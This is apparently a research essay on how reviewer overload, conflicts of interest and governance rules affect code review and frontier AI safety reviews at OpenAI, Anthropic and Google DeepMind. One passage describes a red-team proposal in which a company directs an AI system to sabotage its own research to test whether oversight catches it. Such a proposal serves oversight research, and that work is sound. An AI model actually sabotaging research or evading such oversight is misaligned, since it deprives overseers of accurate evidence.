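*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer, and ten months later the company had nearly reached it. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

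| Share of proposed changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. This is the best evidence that overloaded reviewers do not necessarily let through many more faults. A sudden collapse in quality would probably have shown up in these figures. The AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, or much of the earlier human review may have added little.

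The comparison provides weaker evidence about review than about output. Although He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after adopting AI, no one assigned reviewers heavy or light workloads. More AI-written code, more AI review and less human attention arrived together, so the flat revert rate reflects all three changes together. They acknowledge that counting reverts and quick fixes misses defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

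A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. When people read less code, they also notice fewer faults. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 faults and staff find and revert 40 of them, a revert rate of 4%. Later, 2,000 changes contain 140 faults and staff find and revert 80. The revert rate is still 4%, but the number of unfound faults has risen from 10 to 60. These numbers are invented, and the company's real ones may be very different, but the published rates are not enough to rule out this pattern. The revert rate also gives a misplaced button the same weight as a leak of customer records.

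Code review in open-source AI projects has declined in a similar way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared more than 2,000 code repositories in early 2024 and in the nine months to June 2026. By the end, changes with signs of AI use received 36% as many reviewer comments per line as changes had in early 2024, and changes without such signs received 46% as many. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, the same as before. Counting only whether a review took place would therefore have missed most of the decline.

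Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Multiplying that output by the lower comment rates suggests that total commenting per contributor stayed about the same or rose a little, though this is a rough calculation that combines a median with a pooled average. Similarly, He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the load doubled. In both settings, people seem to have spread a fairly fixed amount of close attention over more code.

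Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read carefully and find nothing to say, and AI tools may produce long stretches of routine code that need little discussion. Bodkin and colleagues treat a falling comment rate as a reason to investigate, not proof that understanding has declined.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most survey respondents reported that AI-written changes had given them more to review. About 61% regarded careless AI-generated submissions from newcomers as a problem, and 26% called them a major problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found, through a survey and interviews, that developers who used AI to review still struggled with the volume, perhaps because those with the most to review had turned to AI for help.

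Adding reviewing capacity can also increase the amount of work to review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared software projects on GitHub that adopted an AI reviewer with projects that did not. In the first month after adoption, people submitted substantially more changes, and the overall workload of the projects' maintainers rose.

### How far AI safety review resembles these jobs

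Under time pressure, patent examiners searched less and programmers approved changes without commenting. Reviewers at AI companies probably also cut the slow, open-ended parts of the job first. A hurried safety team is more likely to cut back on reading long transcripts, following up an expert's odd answer, or asking whether a test was too easy than to skip automated tests. A system card could then list the same tests as before even though the staff had thought much less about the results.

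One researcher's testimony suggests that close reading has already declined at OpenAI. Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam was describing research, not the safety review of a finished model, and one person's account cannot show how common the habit is.

Whether rushed reviewers wrongly approve or wrongly refuse probably depends on how much trouble a refusal causes them. Patent examiners must argue for a rejection, and drug regulators face complaints from manufacturers. An AI company's reviewers work for the company that built the model, so a refusal may mean arguing with their own managers and delaying colleagues' work. That is a stronger reason to expect them to lean towards approval, but a nervous reviewer with too little time could also recommend holding a model back. Nobody has measured which happens more often.

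There are also too few AI releases to measure the effect of time pressure the way Frakes and Wasserman did. Suppose rushed reviews missed a serious fault in 15% of models and unhurried ones in 5%, the same rates as in the corrected drug study. A researcher would need about 140 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At Anthropic's recent pace of one model every four weeks, 280 releases would take more than 21 years. Pooling releases from several companies would take less time but mix different review methods.

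There is also no agreed record of what AI reviewers missed. Researchers who study drug review can count withdrawals and warnings, and those who study patent review can look up what a foreign office decided about the same invention. AI companies mostly find and describe the faults in their own models, as Anthropic did when its monitoring exposed behaviour that the 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview had missed. A company that monitors its models closely will report more missed faults than one that does not, even if its reviewers are better. The count also depends on how many people use the model and what they ask it to do.

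The standards also change. Patent examiners have applied broadly the same legal tests for decades, while Anthropic changed its policy and found its main research benchmarks saturated within months. If reviewers report fewer dangerous capabilities next year, the models may be safer, the tests may be worse, or the company may have raised its threshold for calling a capability dangerous.

Average error rates also matter less when one mistake can cause most of the harm. The Patent Office can grant some bad patents every week and let the courts deal with the important ones. But a single missed fault in a model that can run cyberattacks could outweigh hundreds of correct reviews, and a study of ordinary faults might not show how often reviewers miss rare ones.

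Companies could learn more by planting faults, since they would then know how many there were to find. Bodkin and colleagues describe one such proposal, by Chan and co-authors, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its oversight catches the attempt. To test reviewers the same way, a company could insert a flawed test result or a misleading transcript into some reviews, vary the time allowed, and compare how many faults reviewers found under each time limit. It could run more trials in a few months than it has real releases in years, though reviewers who knew that some faults were planted might look harder than usual.

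## When an overloaded reviewer has a conflict of interest

A reviewer has a conflict of interest when another interest or duty creates a significant risk of distorting their judgement. The reviewer has to disclose the conflict and may have to hand the review to someone whose judgement is not at risk. If reviewers are only short of hours, a company can instead hire more of them, postpone a launch or lighten some reviews. Lawyers, accountants and internal auditors have each had to decide whether too much work can create a conflict of interest, and their answers differ.

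### Public defenders in Florida

American lawyers have gone furthest towards treating overload as a conflict. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7* (2023), part of a model code that individual states adapt for their own use, a lawyer has a conflict when work for one client directly harms another. Under paragraph (a)(2), a lawyer also has one when there is a "significant risk" that other responsibilities or personal interests will materially limit the service a client gets. A lawyer with a conflict may continue only on certain conditions, including that each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

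Under paragraph (a)(2), a lawyer's duties to one client can create a conflict of interest simply by taking up time needed for another. The clients' interests do not have to be opposed, as they are in the familiar case of a lawyer who defends two suspects in the same robbery and cannot blame one without harming the other.

An overloaded public defender's office had a conflict of interest in the case behind the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Order on Prosecution of Criminal Appeals* (1990). Public defenders are government lawyers who represent people too poor to hire their own. In March 1989, the defender for one Florida circuit told an appeal court that 1,005 appeals were waiting for a brief from the office. About 150 new criminal appeals arrived each month, many of them for the same office, according to Clearinghouse's summary of the case. The office was choosing which appeals to pursue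 based on the severity of the sentence, and some clients finished their sentences before anyone filed a brief for them. The appeal court stopped sending the office new appeals, and six counties that faced the cost of replacement lawyers challenged the order.

The Supreme Court approved the order in part and modified it. The judges held that when too many cases force a defender to choose between clients' rights, "a conflict of interest is inevitably created". They told lower courts to appoint other lawyers when a defender asked to withdraw for this reason.

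Anderson's *Funding Gideon's Promise by Viewing Excessive Caseloads as Unethical Conflicts of Interest* explains that the judges had a practical reason for using the word "conflict". Florida's legislature had repealed a separate power to appoint extra lawyers, but another statute still allowed it where the defender had a conflict of interest, so calling the backlog a conflict got the clients a lawyer. The 1990 decision relied on that statute, not on Rule 1.7, although the reasoning is much the same.

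The Supreme Court of Florida applied the ethics rule itself in *Public Defender, Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida v. State of Florida* (2013). Florida's version of paragraph (a)(2) requires a "substantial" risk where the national model requires a "significant" one. Courts elsewhere, including one in California and the Louisiana Court of Appeal (2020), have used almost the same words as the 1990 judges.

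Other judges and legislators disagreed. Before the 2013 decision, a lower Florida court had ruled that an excessive caseload was not a conflict, because the state's official standards covered only traditional conflicts, such as those between co-defendants. The legislature had also barred judges from releasing a defender "based solely upon" excess work or lack of funds. The state Supreme Court overturned the lower court's ruling on caseloads but left the statute in force. It interpreted the statute as letting judges consider overload along with other factors. Two justices dissented in part. Anderson, who supports the Florida reasoning, acknowledges that there was no consensus among legal sources on how overload becomes a conflict under the model rules.

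Anderson also explains why this reasoning would not apply to every busy lawyer. Most lawyers feel short of time, but they can turn away a new client, hire help or ask a colleague to step in. Public defenders generally have to take the cases courts assign. Safety reviewers resemble private lawyers if they can move a review to next month, but are closer to public defenders if they must assess every model by a date someone else has set.

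### What accountants and auditors call a lack of time

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code (IESBA, 2025) covers accountants employed by businesses. Like safety reviewers, they owe their employer good work but sometimes have to give it unwelcome results. Section 230 lists insufficient time, inadequate resources, incomplete information and too little training as things that might create a "self-interest threat" to professional competence and due care. To judge how serious the threat is, accountants consider whether they are working with others, how senior they are, and how closely someone supervises and checks their work.

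IESBA suggests that the accountant get help from someone with the right expertise and make sure there is enough time for the job. If these steps are not enough, the accountant must consider declining the work and, if they decline it, give the reasons.

IESBA covers lack of time, conflicts of interest, and financial interests such as shares and bonuses in separate sections. It warns that a financial interest, such as a large shareholding, might threaten an accountant's objectivity, whereas it treats a lack of time as a threat to competence and care. It calls the lack of time a "self-interest" threat, an odd label that makes more sense if someone who has accepted a job and can't finish it has a personal reason to present it as finished.

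Internal auditors, who check a company's controls from inside and report to its board, have used the broader term "impairment" for anything that weakens their independence or objectivity. Their 2017 definition, reprinted in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024), listed "personal conflict of interest" and "resource limitations (funding)" as separate examples. The institute dropped the entry from its 2024 glossary because the word is not specific to auditing, but it kept the idea.

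The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) lists a budget cut that leaves auditors unable to fulfil their responsibilities among the situations that may impair independence. The head of internal audit must tell the board what effect a shortage of resources will have and how the company will deal with it. The institute now defines a conflict of interest as a situation, activity or relationship that may influence, or appear to influence, an auditor's ability to judge objectively. That definition could be stretched to include overload, but its examples concern things like personal gain, self-protection and favouritism, not workload.

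The auditors' point about budgets concerns the people who control the money more than the auditor's state of mind. An executive who cannot order auditors to drop a finding may still be able to leave them too few people to discover it.

### One reviewer and three launches

Suppose a hypothetical reviewer at an AI company has 40 hours this week to review three launches: a coding agent, a voice model and a cheap chat model. Each review needs 30 hours. The reviewer owns $500,000 in company shares. The reviewer's team built one of the chat model's safeguards, a filter that blocks questions about weapons. The vice-president in charge of the coding agent helps decide the reviewer's next promotion.

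The three reviews need 90 hours, so the reviewer is 50 hours short. Splitting the available time equally would give each launch a little over 13 hours. Finishing the coding agent first would leave ten hours for the voice model and none for the chat model. A careful report on the coding agent would then be no evidence that the other two were reviewed carefully. Louisiana's supreme court noticed the same problem with an overworked public defender, who was giving effective help to the client named in the case but not to other clients.

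If an overloaded reviewer decides which review to cut short, a conflict of interest can arise even without money or ambition. Concluding that the voice model is much like the last one saves the reviewer 20 hours, which is a reason to reach that conclusion before looking closely. The conclusion may still be right. Anthropic, for example, had reasonable grounds for giving Haiku 5.5 a lighter review than its strongest models.

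Anderson cites the legal scholar Darryl Brown, who thinks public defenders should admit they are rationing their time and develop consistent principles for doing it. An AI company could likewise decide before the week begins which kinds of release get a short review. The reviewer would then have less room to find a convenient reason for shortening a review, but would still have too little time for all the work. With two more qualified reviewers, the launches would no longer compete for time, since three people have 120 hours for 90 hours of work.

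They would do nothing about the shares. IESBA recognises a possible threat when an accountant owns shares in the employer and the accountant's decisions might affect their value. How serious the threat is depends on the size of the holding and the accountant's circumstances. If holding back the coding agent would lower the share price by 2%, an objection would cost this reviewer $10,000.

Shareholders also lose money when a faulty model causes a disaster. Suppose the reviewer thinks approving the agent has a 1% chance of causing a 30% fall in the share price. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.30 × $500,000 = $1,500, much less than the $10,000 cost of objecting. If the chance of disaster were higher, approving could have the higher expected cost, so owning shares is not always a reason to approve. It still gives the reviewer a financial stake in the decision, and new recruits would have the same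 stake if the company paid them partly in shares.

The weapons filter raises a different problem, self-review. The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. That presumption would clearly apply if the reviewer ran the filter project. It is less clear whether it applies if teammates built the filter, but the institute also advises that everyone who performs or supervises a review be independent of the activity under review. Twelve months is a long time at an AI company, covering about 13 releases at Anthropic's recent pace.

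Extra staff can solve this problem only if they come from outside the team that built the filter and understand it well enough to find its faults. Suppose testing the filter takes eight of the 30 hours for the chat model. Giving that testing to an outsider would remove the self-review but leave the reviewer with 82 hours of work and only 40 hours to do it.

A reviewer's fear for their career is harder to detect than their shares in the company, which appear in its records. Anderson describes a version of this fear that follows from overload. Clients have an interest in learning that their lawyer has not prepared properly, but the lawyer has an interest in hiding it to keep the job. The reviewer who spent ten hours on the voice model faces the same conflict when writing the report. Admitting that two-thirds of the work is missing may look like a personal failure and may delay a launch that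 senior people want.

More staff would lighten the reviewer's workload, but would not make it safer to tell the vice-president that the coding agent is dangerous. The Institute of Internal Auditors says objectivity may be impaired when auditors' pay and performance ratings are based mainly on the views of the managers they audit. Hoping for a new job can have the same effect as fearing the loss of a current one. North Dakota Courts (2016) warn lawyers that discussing a job with a client's opponent could materially limit the help they give the client. A reviewer who is applying to join the coding agent's team has a similar conflict.

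People also accept too much work for unselfish reasons. Gross argues in *Case Refusal* that public defenders may keep an excessive caseload out of concern for other people's welfare. A safety reviewer may likewise take on the chat model because a hurried review seems better than none. The reviewer would still leave 50 hours of work undone, and a company that looked only for selfish motives would miss this generous one.

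Overload and conflicts of interest need separate remedies. If the company gave the reviewer 90 hours, the reviewer would still own shares, have had a part in the filter and fear the vice-president. Someone without these conflicts would be just as overloaded with only 40 hours.

### Whether overload favours approval

One objection to calling overload a conflict of interest is that conflicts usually push judgement in a particular direction, while overload does not. A reviewer who owns shares in the company usually has a reason to approve. An overloaded reviewer may overlook a dangerous result but may also mistake a harmless one for a threat, so the errors look more random than biased.

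But random errors by reviewers can still produce one-sided results, depending on what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond. Under approval by default, a release goes ahead unless a reviewer objects in time. Every fault that the reviewer fails to find then reaches users, even if the reviewer has no wish to help the company. The share of releases that go out with a serious fault is:

faulty releases = share that have a fault × (1 − share of faults that reviewers find)

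Suppose that 10% of planned releases have a serious fault and that reviewers with enough time find 80% of those faults. Out of 100 planned releases, ten have a fault, reviewers stop eight, and two go out. If overload cuts detection to 50%, reviewers stop five and the other five go out. The share of planned releases that go out with a serious fault rises from 2% to 5%, even though no reviewer is biased towards approval.

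Detection could fall this far even if reviewers were as careful as ever with the work they did. If they fully reviewed 62.5% of releases and did not open the rest, they would find 0.625 × 80% = 50% of the faults. Under approval by default, the unopened releases would go ahead as if reviewers had approved them. The Florida judges in 2013 quoted a legal commentator, Rodger Citron, who observed that overworked defence lawyers fail more often by omitting something than by something they do.

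An overloaded reviewer's false alarms do not make up for missed faults. Wrongly objecting to a safe model delays that model, but it does not stop the release of a faulty model that the same reviewer missed.

A company can instead require explicit approval, so that a model is not released until a reviewer has approved it, even if the reviewer is slow to respond. Reviewers still find 80% of the faults in each model they finish reviewing.

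| What happens if the reviewer is silent | Enough time | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| The release goes ahead | 2% of planned releases go out with a serious fault | 5% go out with a serious fault |
| The release waits | 2% go out with a serious fault | 2% go out with a serious fault, but later |

For the reviewer with three launches due at the end of the week, the coding agent would go out on time, the voice model half a week late, and the chat model a week and a quarter late. Delays hurt the company and the people whom a useful model would have helped. The rule also adds no review capacity, so the backlog would keep growing if launches kept arriving at this rate. But managers can see and measure a delay, unlike a fault that goes unseen because the reviewer had no time to find it.

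Requiring approval works only if reviewers have reviewed what they approve. A reviewer whose backlog is holding up three teams has a strong reason to approve work without reading it. This may explain some of the approvals without comments that He and colleagues counted. If safety reviewers approved 37.5% of releases without reading them, the share of faulty releases would return to 5%.

At Anthropic and OpenAI, an executive decides on major releases, so a reviewer's silence does not formally count as consent. But the executive may not have to wait for a finished review. OpenAI's rules do not let its safety advisers delay a decision, and a fixed launch date can make approval the default in practice. For example, OpenAI's plan to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o would work only if testers found a problem before the launch date.

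When launches are approved by default, people who want one also benefit from keeping reviewers busy. Suppose one executive is responsible for the coding agent's revenue, sets its launch date and decides how many people the review team can hire. That executive can weaken the review without asking anyone for a favourable answer, and may do so unintentionally by keeping the team small to save money. Even if the reviewers have no conflict of interest, the executive does, and the review team lacks independence because someone who gains from approval controls how much it can examine.

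### A reviewer without clients

Rule 1.7 protects clients, to whom lawyers owe loyalty, but a safety reviewer has no clients. The reviewer's employer can decide to give the coding agent 30 hours of review and the voice model 10, just as it decides how its engineers spend their time. If a manager sets the priorities, the reviewer seems to have no competing duties left.

The American Bar Association's conflict-of-interest rule mentions a lawyer's responsibilities to a "third person", meaning someone whose claims on the lawyer could harm a client. This does not extend the rule's protection to the public or make the users of an AI model clients of the reviewer.

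The accountants' and auditors' codes provide a better answer because they apply to employees. An accountant who works for a manufacturer may have no clients, but IESBA still expects them to consider declining work they lack the time to do competently. The duty concerns the quality of the work and the people who rely on it. For a safety review, those people include the decision-maker, who may read the report without knowing how much testing is missing.

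A manager can tell a reviewer which review gets the hours, but that instruction doesn't make a ten-hour review as good as a 30-hour one. Under Rule 1.7, informed consent to a conflict comes from the client who might suffer from it. A chief executive who knows that the reviewer did a third of the work can accept the risk for the company, but cannot consent for someone outside it whom an attacker might harm with a faulty model's help.

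The word "conflict" should be used carefully. If every shortage of time counted, nearly every professional would have a conflict nearly every week, and a decision-maker would learn very little from a declaration. The usual remedies would not solve the problem either. Replacing one overloaded reviewer with another does not produce a proper review, and signing a disclosure does not give the reviewer another 50 hours. At a company whose conflict policy covers only shares and family ties, a reviewer who reported overload as a conflict might find that the complaint had gone to the legal department instead of the person who could move the launch date.

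The label also had legal effects for public defenders. In Florida it allowed judges to appoint other lawyers. It can also make a conviction easier to challenge. Defendants normally have to show that bad lawyering harmed their case, but if their lawyer had a conflict, they may need to show only that the conflict made the lawyer's work worse. Anderson acknowledges that courts may limit this easier test to cases where one lawyer represented several defendants together. Inside an AI company, the label would have no comparable effect unless the company's own rules gave it one.

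If an organisation treats overload purely as a staffing matter, a manager can answer a reviewer's complaint by telling them to prioritise, and the decision-maker may never hear about it. The auditors' idea of impairment avoids much of this problem because it covers a review that lacks resources as well as one whose reviewer has a personal stake. The head of internal audit therefore does not have to prove bias before telling the board.

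On that view, overload impairs a review whenever it leaves necessary work undone. It is also a conflict of interest when the reviewer cannot refuse or postpone any of the work and must decide which review can safely be shortened, because the reviewer then benefits from finding a model harmless. The reviewer with 40 hours is in that position if all three launches must happen on Friday. If the reviewer could postpone two of them, the workload would be an ordinary scheduling problem, but the shares, the filter and the vice-president's influence would still need attention.

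## How companies protect reviewers from those who want the release

An executive can weaken a safety review by keeping the review team small, choosing agreeable reviewers, or deciding on the release before they have finished. How well a company's rules guard against this depends on who appoints the reviewers, who can remove them, who sets their budget, how the company pays them, who can overrule them, and who hears their objections.

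OpenAI and Anthropic both answer some of these questions in their published rules. Both companies leave the final decision on most releases to executives, and neither company's rules cover pay. The rules differ most in what the board of directors learns about a disagreement and from whom.

### OpenAI's advisers

Under an appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the chair and members of the Safety Advisory Group to renewable one-year terms. Leadership also funds the group's work and makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The group does not have the ability to "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it, so leadership can decide without its participation.

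A committee that could block a launch by never finishing its review would have a veto it was not given. Leaders may also need to act within hours, for example to withdraw a model that is helping attackers. But OpenAI already has a fast track for urgent reports, and its rule against committee filibusters covers launches as well as withdrawals. A narrower rule could let leadership act alone only to stop a release or add safeguards.

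The one-year terms give leadership another kind of influence. Suppose a member whose term ends in December objects in October to a launch the chief executive wants. The chief executive can simply let the term run out rather than dismiss the member, and the other members will notice. OpenAI says it wants both continuity and fresh perspectives, but it could get both from non-renewable three-year terms, with a third of the members leaving each year. Members who can't be reappointed have less reason to please the person who decides on reappointments.

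Members of the advisory group are leaders from across the company, so some may run teams that gain from a launch. The appendix has no rule requiring members to step aside when the group reviews their team's work. Under the framework, the group should also make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This discourages advisers from demanding a three-month study when a filter would be enough. But it also means they are expected to consider the launch schedule in their advice, before the decision-maker has weighed it against the danger.

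OpenAI employees have some chance of finding out if leadership overrules the advisory group. The company promises to document the reports that reach the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though access to highly sensitive information may be limited. Anyone who suspects a breach of the framework can report it under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but it does not promise to publish the group's recommendation.

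The board's power to reverse a decision is the strongest check in the appendix. The board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports from leadership, but it depends on the people it oversees for much of its information. The appendix does not provide a way for the advisers to report directly to the board, and directors who have not heard of an objection have little reason to ask about it. A reversal may also come too late, because OpenAI can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights it has released.

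OpenAI strengthened the committee's position in October 2025, when it restructured and made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may attend the for-profit company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. The commitments did not change the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive still appoints.

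OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of how the company governs releases. It adds the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the European Union, as overseers of the most serious risks for EU purposes. The advisers, executives and the heads of several departments can propose changes to this newer framework. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board.

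### Anthropic's officer

Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether the work has enough resources, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive together make the final judgement on each risk report and on any release plans that depend on it.

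Under Anthropic's policy, the officer is a decision-maker. The reviewers are the specialists who draft the risk report and the colleagues who criticise it. The policy includes almost nothing about who appoints these reviewers, who can dismiss them or what they earn, and it does not cover those points for the officer either.

| | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
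|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The chief executive or a delegate | Not stated |
| Who can remove them? | The chief executive or a delegate can decline to renew a one-year term; removal during a term not stated | Not stated |
| Who sets the budget? | The chief executive or a delegate | The officer oversees whether resources are sufficient; who sets the total is not stated |
| How does the company pay them? | Not stated | Not stated |
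| Who can overrule them? | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Decides with the chief executive; no published rule for a disagreement between them |
| Who hears dissent? | Staff can use the Raising Concerns Policy | The officer, an executive who does not report to the officer, or a board member if the complaint is about the officer |

A company listed as "Not stated" may still have a rule about who can dismiss the officer, set out in employment contracts or board minutes that outsiders and most staff cannot read. A tester deciding whether to write an alarming report would want to know whether the officer who receives it can disagree with the chief executive and keep their job.

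The missing information on pay is easier to supply. A company could state publicly that reviewers' bonuses do not depend on launch dates or revenue, and that a board committee, instead of the executive in charge of a product, approves the lead reviewers' pay. Neither arrangement would remove the effect of shares that reviewers already own.

Because one officer has so many duties, that officer knows the policy well, can see when a team lacks people, and cannot pass a hard decision to another department. The arrangement becomes a problem when someone thinks the officer made a mistake. If a tester believes that a launch went ahead without the internal criticism the policy requires, the officer who approved the launch would also interpret that requirement and be one of the people who receive the complaint.

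Anthropic's staff can report concerns anonymously, and they can choose a recipient other than the officer, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient will be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation. According to Anthropic (2026), the company also published an updated reporting policy in March 2026 that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which is useful for a tester who is unsure of the rule.

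The board gets an update on these reports every quarter, including those that the company could not substantiate, so directors can notice similar complaints building up even if the company dismissed each one. But at Anthropic's recent pace, the company could release about three more models between updates. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report of a serious safety risk, but the company itself decides which reports qualify.

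These rules are poorly suited to complaints about the chief executive, who approves risk reports alongside the officer. The policy guarantees a recipient on the board only for complaints about the officer. The alternative executive must not report to the officer but could well report to the chief executive.

Once the officer and the chief executive have approved a risk report, they must promptly send it, along with the internal reviewers' feedback, to Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is an outside body that elects directors to the board, and its members own no shares in Anthropic. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report, so many people could notice if the published version left out something important.

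The board and the Trust normally receive the report after the decision. They have to approve it beforehand only if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in going ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring more approval here is sensible, because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always point to a competitor. The report is also long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) counted 186 pages in the August edition, which would take a director more than six hours to read at two minutes a page.

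### Who can change the rules

Reviewers are only as secure as the rules that protect them, and those rules are often written by the people they restrain. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which leadership may accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

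Of the five versions of its policy that Anthropic issued between February and July 2026, the February rewrite made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. A reviewer could therefore trigger a pause, whatever the commercial cost, by showing that a model had reached that level. The current policy keeps some commitments to delay, but they depend largely on what competitors are doing. In most cases the officer and the chief executive weigh risks against benefits, so a reviewer must persuade them that the risks justify a delay. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

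Other revisions gave outsiders more power. In April, Anthropic let the Trust request an external review of any risk report and required the Trust's approval of the reviewer. In July, it promised to disclose every redaction in a published risk report. But it also stopped giving the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it did this because the company was growing and some of the evidence was highly sensitive.

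The July revision also changed the definition of the threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Under the revised text, a steady or slowing overall rate of progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. There is an argument for this, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and Anthropic says it has been hard to define. But the new wording took effect on 8 July, and the next risk report assessed the models that the company had on 15 July. If a company can change a threshold so soon before measuring itself against it, someone else needs to check the measurement.

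Google DeepMind divides the responsibility among committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a capability level that triggers an alert, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the plan for dealing with the risk. This gives them more power than OpenAI's group, which gives advice. But the framework does not specify who chooses the councils' members, whether they also run products, or who can overrule them, so it covers even fewer of the six questions than the other two companies' rules.

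### The case for internal audit

Banks and other large companies typically employ internal auditors who answer to the board, so that executives don't control everything the board hears. The Institute of Internal Auditors describes this arrangement as three lines. In an AI company, the people who build a model and its safeguards would be the first line, the safety reviewers the second, and internal audit the third.

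In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that internal auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. All of this would help with the weakness in OpenAI's appendix, where directors hear about the advisers' views from the leaders who may have rejected them.

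An auditor would examine how people handled the evidence, without repeating the reviewers' tests. For example, Anthropic reported that in its staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6, it followed up only with the people who gave worrying answers. An auditor could ask why only that group got a second conversation, whether anyone had fixed the method in advance, and whether the chief executive knew about it when approving the release. Asking these questions does not require a doctorate in machine learning or a view on how capable Opus 4.6 was.

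If the chief executive appoints the head of the audit unit, the auditors are no more independent than the reviewers the company already had. A board committee usually makes the appointment instead, approves the unit's budget and the head's pay, and must agree to any dismissal. Directors still need to speak to the auditors without executives in the room, or the unit reports to the board in name only.

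Auditing a review before launch can stop a mistake, but it adds a step to a process that is already short of time. Auditing it afterwards delays nothing and can reveal habits across several launches. Suppose a company releases 13 models a year and its auditors can examine four of the 13 reviews in depth, chosen at random. The first audit can find a fault that every review shares, but if only one review is bad, the auditors have a 4 in 13 chance (about 31%) of examining it. These audits would therefore be better at finding recurring weaknesses than a single disastrous decision. The company could add an audit before launch for any model near a critical threshold.

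Audits also take reviewers' time. In the earlier example of six reviewers, a load of 80% meant an average wait of 2.7 weeks. If audits took up two hours of each reviewer's 40-hour week, or 5%, the load would rise to 84% and the average wait to 3.7 weeks. A company that created an audit unit without adding reviewers could make the overload worse.

Schuett acknowledges that audit adds friction, that management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious at an AI company. Someone who has spent ten years checking loan approvals can see that a form lacks a signature but may not see that a test used a weak scaffold. Auditors hired from the research teams would have the expertise, but they would be judging their friends' work and might want their old jobs back. Pairing a career auditor with a researcher on a fixed assignment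 might work if the researcher did not review projects they had recently worked on.

One good objection is that all this repeats work someone already does. At Anthropic, colleagues criticise each report, an officer oversees the policy, the company regularly reviews how it carries the policy out, an outside firm or organisation does a yearly check, and outside researchers occasionally write reports. Another layer could lead everyone to assume that somebody else has looked. The objection is strongest against an auditor who reruns capability tests or writes a second opinion on the same evidence.

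This objection has less force against an auditor who works for the board all year. Colleagues who criticise a report answer to the same managers as the people who wrote it. Anthropic's policy does not state who carries out the internal reviews or to whom they report. The yearly check covers compliance with the company's own procedures, not whether the conclusions were right. None of these checks would clearly detect that a review team's workload had doubled if the team had still followed every rule. An audit unit would add less at a company that already had a strong board committee with its own technical staff.

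### Checks from outside Anthropic

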